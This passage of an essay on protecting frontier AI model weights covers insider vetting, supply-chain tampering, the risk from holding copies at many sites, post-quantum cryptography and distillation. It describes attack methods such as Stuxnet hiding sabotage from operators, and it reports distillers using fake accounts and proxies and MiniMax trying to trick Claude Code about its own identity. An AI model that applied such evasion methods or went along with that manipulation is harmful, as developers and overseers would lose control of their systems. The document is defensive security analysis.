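The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Several of these rules would have applied to Ding, who had a second job and traveled to China for it. But he hid his work in China from Google, so a duty to report is only useful if somebody checks.

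The draft's stronger protection is the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present in every secure area at all times. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. A visiting repair worker needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company must log what the visitor does. Oakley was an escort, which is a good reason to require a second person who can watch the first.

Keeping two people in one area around the clock takes about ten employees. A week has 168 hours, so one post needs just over four people working 40 hours each, and covering holidays and illness raises that to about five. That is a small cost for one server hall on a campus worth billions, but it becomes much larger if the company has many secure areas.

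Dual authorization applies the same idea to commands. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights or their encryption keys, and at least one must be SenL-5. The company can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a secret key k. It picks a random number r and gives one person r and the other k − r. Adding the two numbers gives the key, but neither person can learn anything about k from their own number, provided that the arithmetic wraps around like a clock. Real systems often let a subset of people rebuild the key, such as any three of five, so that the company doesn't lose access to its model if one person resigns.

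Suppose 20 people can approve such operations, and each has the same invented 1 in 1,000 chance as before of becoming a thief in a given year. The chance that both people in a given pair do so in the same year is one in a million. There are 190 possible pairs, so the yearly chance that any pair does so is about 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 50 that at least one person does.

The real chance is higher because people don't decide independently. Friends can recruit each other, and one state can pressure both. A thief may not need a knowing accomplice, since a colleague might approve a request as a favor without reading it, much as somebody scanned Ding's badge. Rotating the pairs makes such arrangements harder. Neither rule helps once a technician can read the key from a server's memory, so the two-person rule has to cover repairs as well as commands.

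The draft also counts offices connected to the air-gapped network as secure areas, so a researcher needs SenL-5 to work in one without an escort, even though the draft describes that level as the one for people in charge of the weights. A company with 500 researchers on the network must either give most of them its highest level, which lengthens the list it was trying to shorten, or have escorts watch them all day. A later version of the SL5 Task Force's screening rules refers to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which would cover a much smaller group.

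### Private vetting or government clearances

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be enough against the most capable states. A recent case at Oak Ridge shows one reason vetting can fall short. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Oak Ridge National Laboratory Employee Sentenced To Federal Prison* (2026), Portia Anyamba, a former brigadier general in the South African Air Force, worked in the laboratory's national security program office while applying for a clearance. On her SF-86, she denied having contact with foreign officials, and she asked her references not to mention the embassy.

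A company that phoned the same references might have heard nothing worrying. But the FBI knew that the man she was meeting was a South African intelligence officer, and its agents watched one meeting. In November 2024 they stopped her when she was on her way to another, carrying a laptop he had asked her to bring. She received six months in prison. No private employer has that kind of information, or the power to follow a suspect and seize a laptop. The case also shows a limit of clearances, because she was already working in the office while the government was still checking her.

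People with clearances can also face harsher legal penalties. Anyamba's false answers were a federal crime because she gave them to the government. Someone who lied on a company's private form would normally only lose the job. Disclosing secret nuclear data, as Oakley did, carries up to ten years in prison for each offense. Trade secret theft has the same maximum, but Ding's sentence suggests a court may punish it much less severely. Weights on a leased parcel would be trade secrets unless the government classified them.

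Other laws restrict monitoring by private companies. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether close monitoring of staff is feasible under the privacy rules of California and Illinois. Many leading AI researchers work in California, so putting a data center in Kentucky would not remove the problem.

Private vetting has the advantage that a company can start without waiting for a government decision, repeat checks as often as it likes, and look for the business conflicts that mattered in Ding's case. The SL5 Task Force is developing both a formal partnership that uses government investigators and a private system that companies can run themselves. It expects the partnership to give the strongest assurance, though that may need new laws. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that includes work on personnel security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly think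 that protecting research ideas from leading states could require intensive vetting and limits on remote work and travel, with government support for some measures.

The strongest objection to clearances is that they would exclude many foreign researchers. The government normally clears only US citizens, and a large share of the AI researchers at American companies come from abroad. Excluding them would slow the companies down and could send people with valuable knowledge to competitors. Supporters of a citizenship rule can reply that a hostile state may threaten researchers' relatives who live there, and that American investigators can hardly check records in such a country.

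The cases above only partly support such a rule. It would have kept out Ding, a Chinese national, but not Koval, Seborer, Oakley or Teixeira. Thiergart and colleagues list the screening of non-citizens and of staff in foreign offices among their open questions.

The effect on hiring depends largely on how many people the rule covers. If a company needs only 20 people in charge of the weights, it can probably fill those jobs with citizens and let foreign colleagues do research outside the weight enclave. If every researcher on the isolated network needs a clearance, the rule could severely limit hiring.

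Federal land could help with the small group. While negotiating the lease, a tenant could ask the government to vet those 20 people, although DOE might need a classified project or new legal authority before it could agree. The tenant could also ask for regular briefings from DOE's counterintelligence staff, who worked with the FBI on both the Oakley and Anyamba cases.

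## Test the supply chain

Background checks cover people, but not the equipment they install. An AI data center accepts authorized deliveries of thousands of servers, along with network gear, cooling pumps, software updates and concrete. A guard at the gate can check a driver's papers and search the truck for explosives, but can't see an extra circuit inside a chip or a few altered lines in a server's firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its hardware. A tampered server can therefore pass through the gate and be installed inside the fence.

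### From chip factory to rack

Many companies help build and deliver a server for an AI data center. One company designs the AI chips, and another, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes them. Others supply the memory, network cards and firmware. An assembler builds the server, a freight company delivers it, and an installer bolts it into a rack. Updates continue for as long as the server runs.

| Stage | What an attacker could do | Who could notice | Influence of the site's owner |
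|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Weaken a security feature or add a hidden function | The chip company's reviewers | None |
| Chip manufacture | Add circuitry, or copy the secret keys stored in each chip | The chip company, by comparing finished chips with the design | None |
| Firmware development | Hide a back door in the code | The firmware company, the assembler or outside researchers | None |
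| Server assembly | Fit an extra or counterfeit part | The assembler, or a buyer who inspects samples | Slight: a lease can restrict equipment from certain countries |
| Shipping and storage | Open the box and alter the machine | A buyer who checks seals, serial numbers and firmware | Some, if the server waits in a guarded store on the site |
| Installation | Swap a part or add a device | The tenant's staff, if somebody watches the installer | Some, if the owner controls who enters |
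| Updates | Send malicious code through the normal channel | The vendor, or a tenant who tests updates first | None |
| Disposal | Recover data from discarded drives | The tenant | Some, if guards search what leaves |

An attacker who can change a chip during manufacture gains the most, because the change can bypass every other protection, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. Manufacture is also probably the hardest stage to attack, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a back door added at a chip factory.

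There is better evidence for tampering during delivery. Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, leaked a document describing how agency staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign targets, fitted it with hidden devices and sent it on. Other leading states can presumably do the same to American shipments.

### The embassy that arrived with bugs in its walls

Buildings have a supply chain too. The United States broke ground on a new embassy complex in Moscow in 1979. It knew the Soviets had bugged Western embassies before, but its intelligence agencies believed they could neutralize any devices they found. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987), the Americans installed perimeter sensors and cameras to monitor construction, but "mishaps" soon disabled them.

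Working sensors would not have stopped the main attack, because Soviet factories cast the concrete sections off site, with no American supervision, before laborers lifted them into place. The committee compared the project with the embassy the Soviet Union was building in Washington at about the same time.

| | US embassy in Moscow | Soviet embassy in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Soviet factories cast it elsewhere | Workers poured it on site |
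| Materials | Less exacting checks, which officials did not allow to slow the work | Soviet staff inspected everything before use and often stopped work |
| Supervision | 20 to 30 Americans for 600 to 800 laborers | About 30 Soviets for about 100 laborers |
| Floor plans | Named nearly every office | Mostly just "office area" |

Americans had warned about the building since 1979, but Soviet workers stayed on the site until the summer of 1985. Inspectors then found listening devices throughout the structure. The government had already spent about $23 million on the building, but the committee recommended demolishing it because nobody could be sure of finding every device. The United States instead replaced the top floors, using American workers and materials, and the embassy opened in 2000.

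The old embassy had a similar problem. In 1984, Americans found bugs in its typewriters. The typewriters had come in an unsecured shipment and had been transmitting for years, according to a 1990 entry in the Congressional Record posted by the Federation of American Scientists. *Cleaning the Bug House*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Representative Henry Hyde's complaint, also from 1990, that American officials did not take "elementary precautions" against known techniques.

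A data center in Kentucky is in a much better position than an embassy in Moscow, where the hostile state supplied both the concrete and the workers, but the comparison of supervisors is still useful. DOE expects about 8,000 construction jobs at Paducah. If all those workers were on site at once, the Soviet ratio would require 2,400 supervisors, and even the inadequate American ratio would require 200 to 400. A developer is unlikely to pay for 2,400, so it makes more sense to closely watch only the crews that build and cable the server rooms.

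Developers also buy prefabricated power and cooling units to save time, so some of the construction happens in factories that the site's guards don't protect. The tenant would need its own inspector in those factories or would have to take the units apart on arrival.

### Natanz had no internet link

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was partly underground and heavily guarded, and its control systems had no direct internet connection. Malicious software called Stuxnet got in anyway. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes how it reprogrammed industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as valves and motors, and hid the changes from operators.

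The plant used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) explains that an early version of Stuxnet closed valves to raise the gas pressure, while replaying 21 seconds of earlier sensor readings in a loop so that the control room saw nothing unusual. A later version sped up the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) says Stuxnet could have been responsible.

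The Stuxnet attackers reached the Natanz plant through its suppliers. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Patient Zero* (2014) identifies the first five victims as organizations in Iran's industrial control business, one of which made enrichment centrifuges. Stuxnet also logged its own spread, and Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that a researcher at the security company Symantec concluded from the log that every infection had started outside the plant.

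Accounts differ on how Stuxnet got into the plant. Langner concluded that somebody had to install the early version on a computer, probably an engineer's laptop, or pass on an infected file on a USB stick. The later version could spread by itself, and stolen digital certificates made it look like legitimate software to Windows. A Dutch newspaper reported that the software arrived inside a water pump, but according to SecurityWeek, former CIA director Michael Hayden could not confirm this. All of these accounts involve something or someone the plant had let in. A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* describes the plant's contractors as "soft targets with legitimate access".

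Stuxnet only had to get in and damage equipment, but someone stealing weights also has to get them out. If a supplier's laptop infects an air-gapped AI network, the malicious code could damage the servers or corrupt the model immediately. To steal the weights, it would have to send them out within the outbound limit or copy them onto a device that somebody carries out. A technician's laptop can hold a terabyte, so a careful tenant would keep its own diagnostic laptops on site and never let them leave. Guards who search bags at the exit could help enforce that rule.

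The same trick could work on the controllers that run a data center's cooling. During the pressure attack at Natanz, the operators' screens kept showing normal values, so a site where sabotage is a concern should have some sensors that do not report through those controllers.

### An update from a trusted vendor

SolarWinds sells Orion, which administrators use to monitor their networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got into the company's systems. The intruders first inserted harmless test code into Orion. From February 2020 they hid a back door in a file that SolarWinds included in its regular updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the attackers chose a much smaller group of valuable ones to spy on.

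The update came from the real vendor through its usual channel, and customers who installed it promptly were following standard security advice. FireEye, a security company, found the back door only after noticing an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after attackers inserted it.

DOE was among the victims. Its *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) reported that the malware had reached only business networks and had not affected essential national security work, including that of the department's nuclear weapons agency. DOE disconnected the vulnerable software. However, a former senior official told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Fortune (2021), that the hackers had obtained the private schedules of department officials, including the energy secretary's.

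The same article describes a more basic problem at the Federal Aviation Administration, which struggled for weeks to work out how many of its servers ran SolarWinds software. An organization can't quickly remove a compromised product if it doesn't know where it's installed.

The Orion back door would have been nearly useless for theft on an air-gapped network, but attackers can build sabotage code that runs without an outside connection, as they did with Stuxnet. Air gaps therefore make a poisoned update less dangerous but don't remove the need to test updates.

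### Management chips and shared code

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the server remotely, even when the main processor is off. Whoever controls the BMC can usually take over the server.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware that could let an attacker bypass the login remotely. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* noted that it could affect many devices. Several server brands use MegaRAC, so a tenant who buys from two manufacturers for safety may still depend on one supplier's code.

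Federal civilian agencies had three weeks to deal with the flaw. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives June 25 as the date CISA listed it and July 16 as the deadline. CISA's deadline does not bind private companies, so a tenant on a leased federal parcel could have left the flaw in place for a year without breaking that rule.

AI companies have also had trouble with shared software. In May 2026, attackers planted malicious code in TanStack, a widely used open-source library (free code that other programs build on). According to CyberInsider (2026), the wider campaign involved hundreds of malicious packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral's projects.

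OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attack reached two employees' devices. The malware stole a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories, which also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps and prove they are genuine. OpenAI found no evidence that it had lost intellectual property or that anyone had misused the certificates. It replaced them anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12.

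The certificates in this case were for consumer apps, but a weight enclave relies on similar signatures to decide which code may run. Anyone who holds the signing keys can approve malicious code, so a company should protect the keys as carefully as the weights.

OpenAI had already started rolling out a setting that blocks packages published too recently, but the two devices had not received it. Waiting a few days gives other people time to find malicious code. A wait that short would not have helped against SolarWinds, where the back door stayed hidden for months. Waiting also delays repairs to flaws like the one in AMI's firmware. A company with an isolated network can wait longer with less risk, because most outside attackers cannot reach unrepaired flaws.

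### Inventories, inspections and samples

The SL5 draft relies heavily on a US government guide to supply-chain risk, NIST SP 800-161. It calls for an inventory of every supplier, what it provides and how critical that is. The company has to assess its suppliers continuously, buy from several where it can, and keep lists of approved manufacturers to avoid counterfeits. It also has to pass its security requirements down to subcontractors through contracts, with checks on suppliers four or five steps removed. The draft applies its staff sensitivity levels to developers at outside companies as well.

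Inspectors examine critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. An X-ray can reveal an extra component on a circuit board, especially when compared with an image of a board known to be genuine. It would be much less likely to reveal a small change inside a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

For AI chips, Thiergart and colleagues also want the buyer to test a sample before accepting delivery. The tests should confirm three things:

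- The rest of the server cannot read the chip's protected memory.
- The chip can produce a valid cryptographic proof of its identity and configuration.
- The chip rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature.

How much a sample reveals depends on how many chips the attacker has altered. If the attacker altered a fraction f of a large shipment and the buyer tests m chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

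1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips and tests 300, using tests that always recognize an altered chip. If the attacker altered 1% of the chips, the company has a 95% chance of catching one. If the attacker altered only ten, the chance falls to about 3%, and the company would have to test about 26,000 chips to get back to 95%. Sampling is therefore likely to find a careless or widespread problem but miss a few altered chips aimed at one customer.

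The assumption about the tests is also optimistic. They check that the security features work, but a chip with a hidden back door could pass all three.

A company can make targeting harder by not revealing which servers will hold the weights. The plans for the American embassy in Moscow labeled the sensitive offices for Soviet builders, and a detailed purchase order could similarly identify the sensitive servers. The company could order the same model of server for the whole site, then choose at random which ones go into the weight enclave. This helps only if the enclave is a small part of the site.

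### Protections that have to start at the chip company

The SL5 draft calls for tamper resistance in future chips, which has to cover every part that handles unencrypted weights. A chip might, for example, erase its secrets when it detects an attempt to open it. The protection also has to cover design, manufacturing and assembly, because a tamper seal doesn't help if someone altered the chip before it was sealed.

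Chipmakers cannot add most of these features after tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell buyers to state their security requirements while the chip is still being designed, and to write them into purchase contracts. They warn that such features take years to develop, and they list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time. The draft's target is SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so buyers who have not yet discussed this with chip companies may already be late.

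*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important work in AI security, based on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. The module has yet to be designed and built, so no tenant can buy one for a campus opening next year.

A very large buyer may be able to influence a chip company's plans, and some AI companies design their own chips, but a property developer that leases federal land and rents out space probably can't do either. The supply-chain question therefore has to go to whoever buys the servers, even if another company signed the lease.

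The US government's Trusted Foundry program gives it access to vetted chip suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use the program only if they do contract work for the government, so leasing government land is not enough to qualify. Even with access, the program would probably not supply the main AI chips, because the most advanced factories are mostly outside it. It could be more useful for smaller parts, such as the chips in network encryptors or the controllers that store secret keys.

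### What the land contributes

Federal land can help protect the construction site, but it does very little to protect the servers. In a controlled laboratory area, gate staff can check construction workers and guards can watch stored equipment overnight. These measures make it harder to plant a device in a wall, but they can fail. Foreign workers with false documents got into the Y-12 complex several times. The site also loses these protections if the agency leaves the parcel outside its fence, as the Air Force prefers to do.

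The lease can add rules about where equipment comes from. Under the Oak Ridge clause, for example, a tenant would have had to tell DOE before switching to certain equipment from a country such as China. But that kind of rule would not have caught the Russian back door in an American company's software or the flaw in AMI's firmware.

DOE is also not an obvious choice to check a tenant's suppliers. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy's Exposure to Information Technology* (2026) reports that the department has made progress in managing these risks. But auditors found that DOE had no accurate inventory of its critical software and did not always assess technology purchases, even when the vendor had foreign owners. A later audit by the same office, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program*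 (2026), found outdated security terms in contracts for DOE's contractors and subcontractors. So a lease that copied DOE's standard supply-chain language could be out of date when the tenant signed it.

The tenant, or the AI company renting space from it, has to arrange nearly everything else itself: the supplier inventory, factory visits, sample tests, update checks and early talks with chip companies. This work costs about the same in an ordinary industrial park.

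A government can share secret intelligence about suppliers, which a private landlord cannot. An agency might know that a foreign intelligence service has an agent inside a freight company or access to a firmware vendor's network. A tenant negotiating a lease could ask for prompt warnings about such threats, but would probably need a few employees with security clearances to receive the details.

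## Count the copies of the weights held elsewhere

Even a site with strong physical, network, personnel and hardware security protects only the copy of the weights inside it. A company that sells a model to the public normally keeps many other copies, and a thief can target the least protected one. An evaluator therefore needs a list of all the copies and who can read each one.

### How one model ends up in many places

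Distributed inference means serving a model to users from many data centers. The company's routing software sends each question to a data center with free capacity, where servers compute the answer. Those servers may need any part of the model to produce the next word, so each site stores a complete copy of the weights.

Companies keep copies of the weights at several sites mainly because one site rarely has enough chips and electricity. Using several sites also keeps the model available if one fails, and some customers want their data to stay in their own country. Being close to users matters less than people often assume, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel through 10,000 kilometers of fiber and back, while a model takes many seconds to write a long answer.

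Each site also holds many copies in its servers' memory. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and each AI chip has 192 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone need six chips, so in practice the company might run each copy on an eight-chip server. A site with 8,000 such chips could then hold 1,000 working copies. The same staff and software usually control all of them, so counting the site once is reasonable.

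| Where a copy sits | What it contains | Outsiders who may be able to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training site | The final weights, plus checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) | The data center's owner |
| The developer's serving sites | The current model and often older or smaller versions | The landlord or the company renting out the servers |
| Other companies' clouds | The versions sold through that cloud | The cloud company's engineers and technicians |
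| Backups | Whatever the developer could not afford to lose | The storage provider |
| Customer and government installations | One version, possibly for years | The customer's administrators |

Backups and checkpoints are easy to forget because nobody works with them every day. If the unverified numbat files are real, they came from a checkpoint.

Anthropic's Claude, for example, is sold through four channels, and each can use data centers in several countries. Anthropic sells access directly, and in November 2025 it announced that Claude would be available through Microsoft's cloud as well as Amazon's and Google's.

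The number of sales channels is only a starting point for the count. A cloud company adds a copy if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it passes each question to servers the developer controls, so the evaluator has to ask where the computing happens. If a developer moved its training to a guarded federal campus and kept selling through the same channels, nearly all the entries on its list of copies would stay the same.

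Counting copies is pointless when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can download them. As RAND put it, securing specific copies of such a model no longer has any value.

### Twenty sites at 2 percent

Suppose a developer has n sites with copies of the weights, and each site has a chance p of losing its copy in a given year. If the sites' risks are independent, the formula used earlier for insiders gives the chance of at least one loss:

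1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 sites has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss is 33% a year. Suppose the developer moves one site onto well-guarded land, and this cuts that site's risk to 0.2%. The chance of at least one loss falls only to 32%, because the other 19 sites are no safer.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
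|---|---|
| 20 sites at 2% | 33% |
| 19 sites at 2%, one at 0.2% | 32% |
| 20 sites at 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 2 sites at 2% | 4.0% |
| One site at 2%, one at 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 sites at 0.2% | 0.4% |

Closing 18 of 20 ordinary sites gives almost the same protection as making all 20 ten times safer. Guarded land also helps more when there are fewer copies. Moving one site onto it barely changes the risk when there are 20 sites, but nearly halves it when there are two.

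Nobody knows the real value of p, and too few thefts are on record to estimate it. But if the sites are about equally exposed, securing one of 20 can remove at most roughly a twentieth of the total risk, whatever p is. A developer would gain more if its other sites were all much safer than the one it moved.

### When the sites share an administrator

The formula holds only if a break-in at one site makes no difference to the others. But one team usually sends each new version of the model to every site, using the same software, logins and store of encryption keys. An attacker who takes over that shared system can read the weights everywhere without breaking into any building. A flaw in software that all the sites use can also expose them all at about the same time, as the SharePoint flaws of 2025 did to hundreds of organizations.

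We can split each site's 2% into a local part, from events such as a burglary or a bribed technician, and a shared part, from events that hit all the sites together. We assume that secure land cuts only the local part, by a factor of ten.

| Source of each site's 2% risk | 20 sites | 20 sites, one on secure land | 2 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| All local | 33% | 32% | 4% |
| Half local, half shared | 19% | 18% | 3% |
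| All shared | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the first column, shared administration lowers the chance of losing at least one copy, because sites that fail together concentrate the losses in fewer years. That reduction depends on each site's total risk staying at 2%, but a shared system will usually add a new risk to the local ones.

If the shared system adds a 5% yearly chance of compromise to a local risk of 2% per site, the total yearly risk is about 37% for 20 sites and 9% for two. A company with a single site on very secure land, with a local risk of 0.2%, would still face slightly more than 5%. Better fences or fewer sites can't reduce the risk below 5%, because they don't stop a thief who gets in through the administrators' shared system.

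It therefore helps to ask who could read the weights at more than one site with a single login. Different clouds have different administrators, so their risks are more independent, but the developer's release system may still reach all of them. The developer can give each site its own keys, accounts and approvers, but that takes more people and slows updates. Keeping two authorized people on duty around the clock takes about ten employees, so doing it separately at 20 sites would take about 200.

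### Fewer sites and smaller models

RAND recommends centralizing all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with controlled access and monitoring. The arithmetic supports this, but following the advice would be expensive for a company that sells to the public. The company would have to find enough chips and power in a few places, accept longer outages when a site failed, and perhaps give up customers who want the model inside their own cloud or country. Each remaining site would also need more outbound bandwidth to send its larger share of the answers, which would weaken any limit on outbound data there.

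A developer can also limit what people can do with the copies it keeps. RAND pointed out that most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to the full weights. An engineer may need to run the model without opening the file, so the company can put the weights behind interfaces that answer requests but resist copying. This works at every site and is much cheaper than closing one.

Another compromise is to serve only smaller models widely and keep the most capable one at one or two sites. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows this. A company designates the models that need full protection, and lower-risk models can run outside the weight enclaves. For instance, the strongest model might write a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

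How much a company loses by holding back its best model depends on how it earns its money. A company that uses the model mostly for in-house research loses little, but one that sells access to it would be withholding its main product while competitors sell theirs. Smaller models are also faster to steal, because a limit on outbound data protects a file in proportion to its size. They may still be worth stealing, since this year's small model can be as good as an older large one.

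### Copies that the host cannot read

Confidential computing leaves the copies where they are but is meant to make them useless to the people who run the building. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and its key server releases the decryption key only to a chip with a valid attestation, a signed proof that the chip is running approved software. If this halved the risk at each of the 20 sites, from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one loss would fall from 33% to 18%, a much larger reduction than moving one site onto secure land would achieve.

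The chip is the weak point, because cheap physical attacks have already extracted the keys that certify a machine. Scher and Thiergart (2024) cautioned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Researchers have proposed better designs. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research architecture in which the AI chip controls access to its own memory and the developer does not have to trust the server's ordinary processor. The key server also needs to be protected as strongly as the weights, because it can unlock every copy.

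### One building for each enclave

The strictest remedy is the SL5 draft's rule that keeps each weight enclave in one building, with no direct network link to any other enclave. The rule stops a break-in at one enclave from spreading over a network to the next, but it does not cap the number of copies. It also means that large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

This rule would hinder training most. When several campuses train one model together, each works on different data and they repeatedly combine their changes to the weights. If the model updated every ten seconds, an invented but modest pace, it would update 8,640 times a day. Campuses that swapped drives daily could combine their changes only once a day, and their versions of the model would diverge between swaps. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule, and they list it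 as an open question.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar limit as a way for countries to check that nobody is secretly training a large model. One idea is to let a group of chips, say 128, exchange data quickly among themselves but give the group a very slow connection to the outside. Answers to users would fit through that connection, but the traffic needed for joint training with other groups would not. A hardware cap that stops weights from leaving therefore also tends to prevent distributed training, although training methods that exchange less data could change this. Scher and Thiergart expect such advances to let many data centers act as one.

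The same authors also see a benefit in keeping a model in one place. Because monitoring every running copy is difficult, they suggest using strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data center and then watching that data center closely.

A company that accepted the rule would want one very large campus instead of several medium ones. Federal land could help, because a few government reservations have room for enormous buildings and their power plants, but an equally large private site would offer the same advantage.

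### Weights on the move

Every copy of the weights has to be sent to its site. A developer that sends a new version to 20 sites each month makes 240 transfers a year, many of them over cables that cross public ground. Fences at the sites don't protect those cables, so the transfers depend on encryption.

To set up an encrypted connection, two sites usually use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, which works even if they have shared no secret before and someone is listening. They then use that key with a much faster cipher to encrypt the file. An eavesdropper who cannot break either step can still record everything. If the public-key step becomes breakable years later, the eavesdropper can recover the key and decrypt the whole recording.

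This old worry became more pressing in December 2026. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI explained part of the reason in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). It reports that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

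The companies wrote that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency. The companies named no algorithm and are not publishing their methods. Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and gave the broadest public hint. Tsai quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key cryptography, is affected.

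The announcement is a reason to hurry to protect model weights, but it does not mean that thieves can now read encrypted transfers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read it as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that researchers still expect the attacks to improve.

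Some consequences follow if Prince's advice is right:

- Recorded transfers are the main exposure. A thief who recorded one in 2026 and could decrypt it in 2028 would get a two-year-old model, which would probably have lost much of its commercial value but could still be dangerous in the wrong hands.
- Weights in storage should be safer, because companies normally encrypt stored files with the faster kind of cipher. Some systems protect the key to that cipher with public-key cryptography, so the whole chain needs checking.
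- The SL5 draft's two encryptors in a row would not be enough by themselves. Even if they come from different manufacturers, both fail together if they use the same vulnerable mathematics.
- Signatures are exposed too. A weight enclave accepts only signed software, and confidential computing relies on signed attestations. A forged signature could let an attacker in, and replacing an identity key that the manufacturer burned into a chip may mean replacing the chip.

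Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems to the new standards several years from now. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Until a developer has finished switching, it can move weights by courier on encrypted drives. If the two sites already share a secret key, they don't need the public-key step. The developer should also ask each cloud company that hosts its model when it will finish switching, because the weights travel over the host's links as well.

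According to the statement, the companies also restricted access to the results and tightened security around their most capable models. The model that found the weaknesses is presumably now a more attractive target, since a thief who copied its weights might be able to use it to find the same weaknesses.

### Capability without the weights

A rival can also gain from a model without copying its weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the target model's answers. Each training step slightly adjusts the rival model's weights to make the recorded answer more probable. Distillation works best when the answers include the target's step-by-step reasoning, because the rival's model can then learn the method as well as the result.

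Developers routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

The rival still needs chips, researchers and other training data, and its model will not be identical to the original. But very little data has to leave the target. Just Security, an online publication on law and security, reported Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had questioned Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts. They had more than 16 million exchanges in total, or about 670 per account. If each answer had 1,000 tokens of two bytes each (an average assumed here for illustration), the answers would total 32 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of a one-terabyte model. They would also leave through the normal service, sent to what look like paying customers, so an outbound limit strict enough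 to stop them would also keep the company from serving its real customers.

### The September 2026 advisory

The fullest public accusation is the joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies wrote that six firms had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of these firms' development strategy.

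| Firm | Period given | American models the agencies say it used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Versions of Claude, including Fable 5, and of GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models |
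| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Opus |

According to the agencies, the firms reached the models directly, through cloud providers, and through resellers that hide who the customer is. They also used a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations" to get around American companies' regional restrictions, and shared bulk premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

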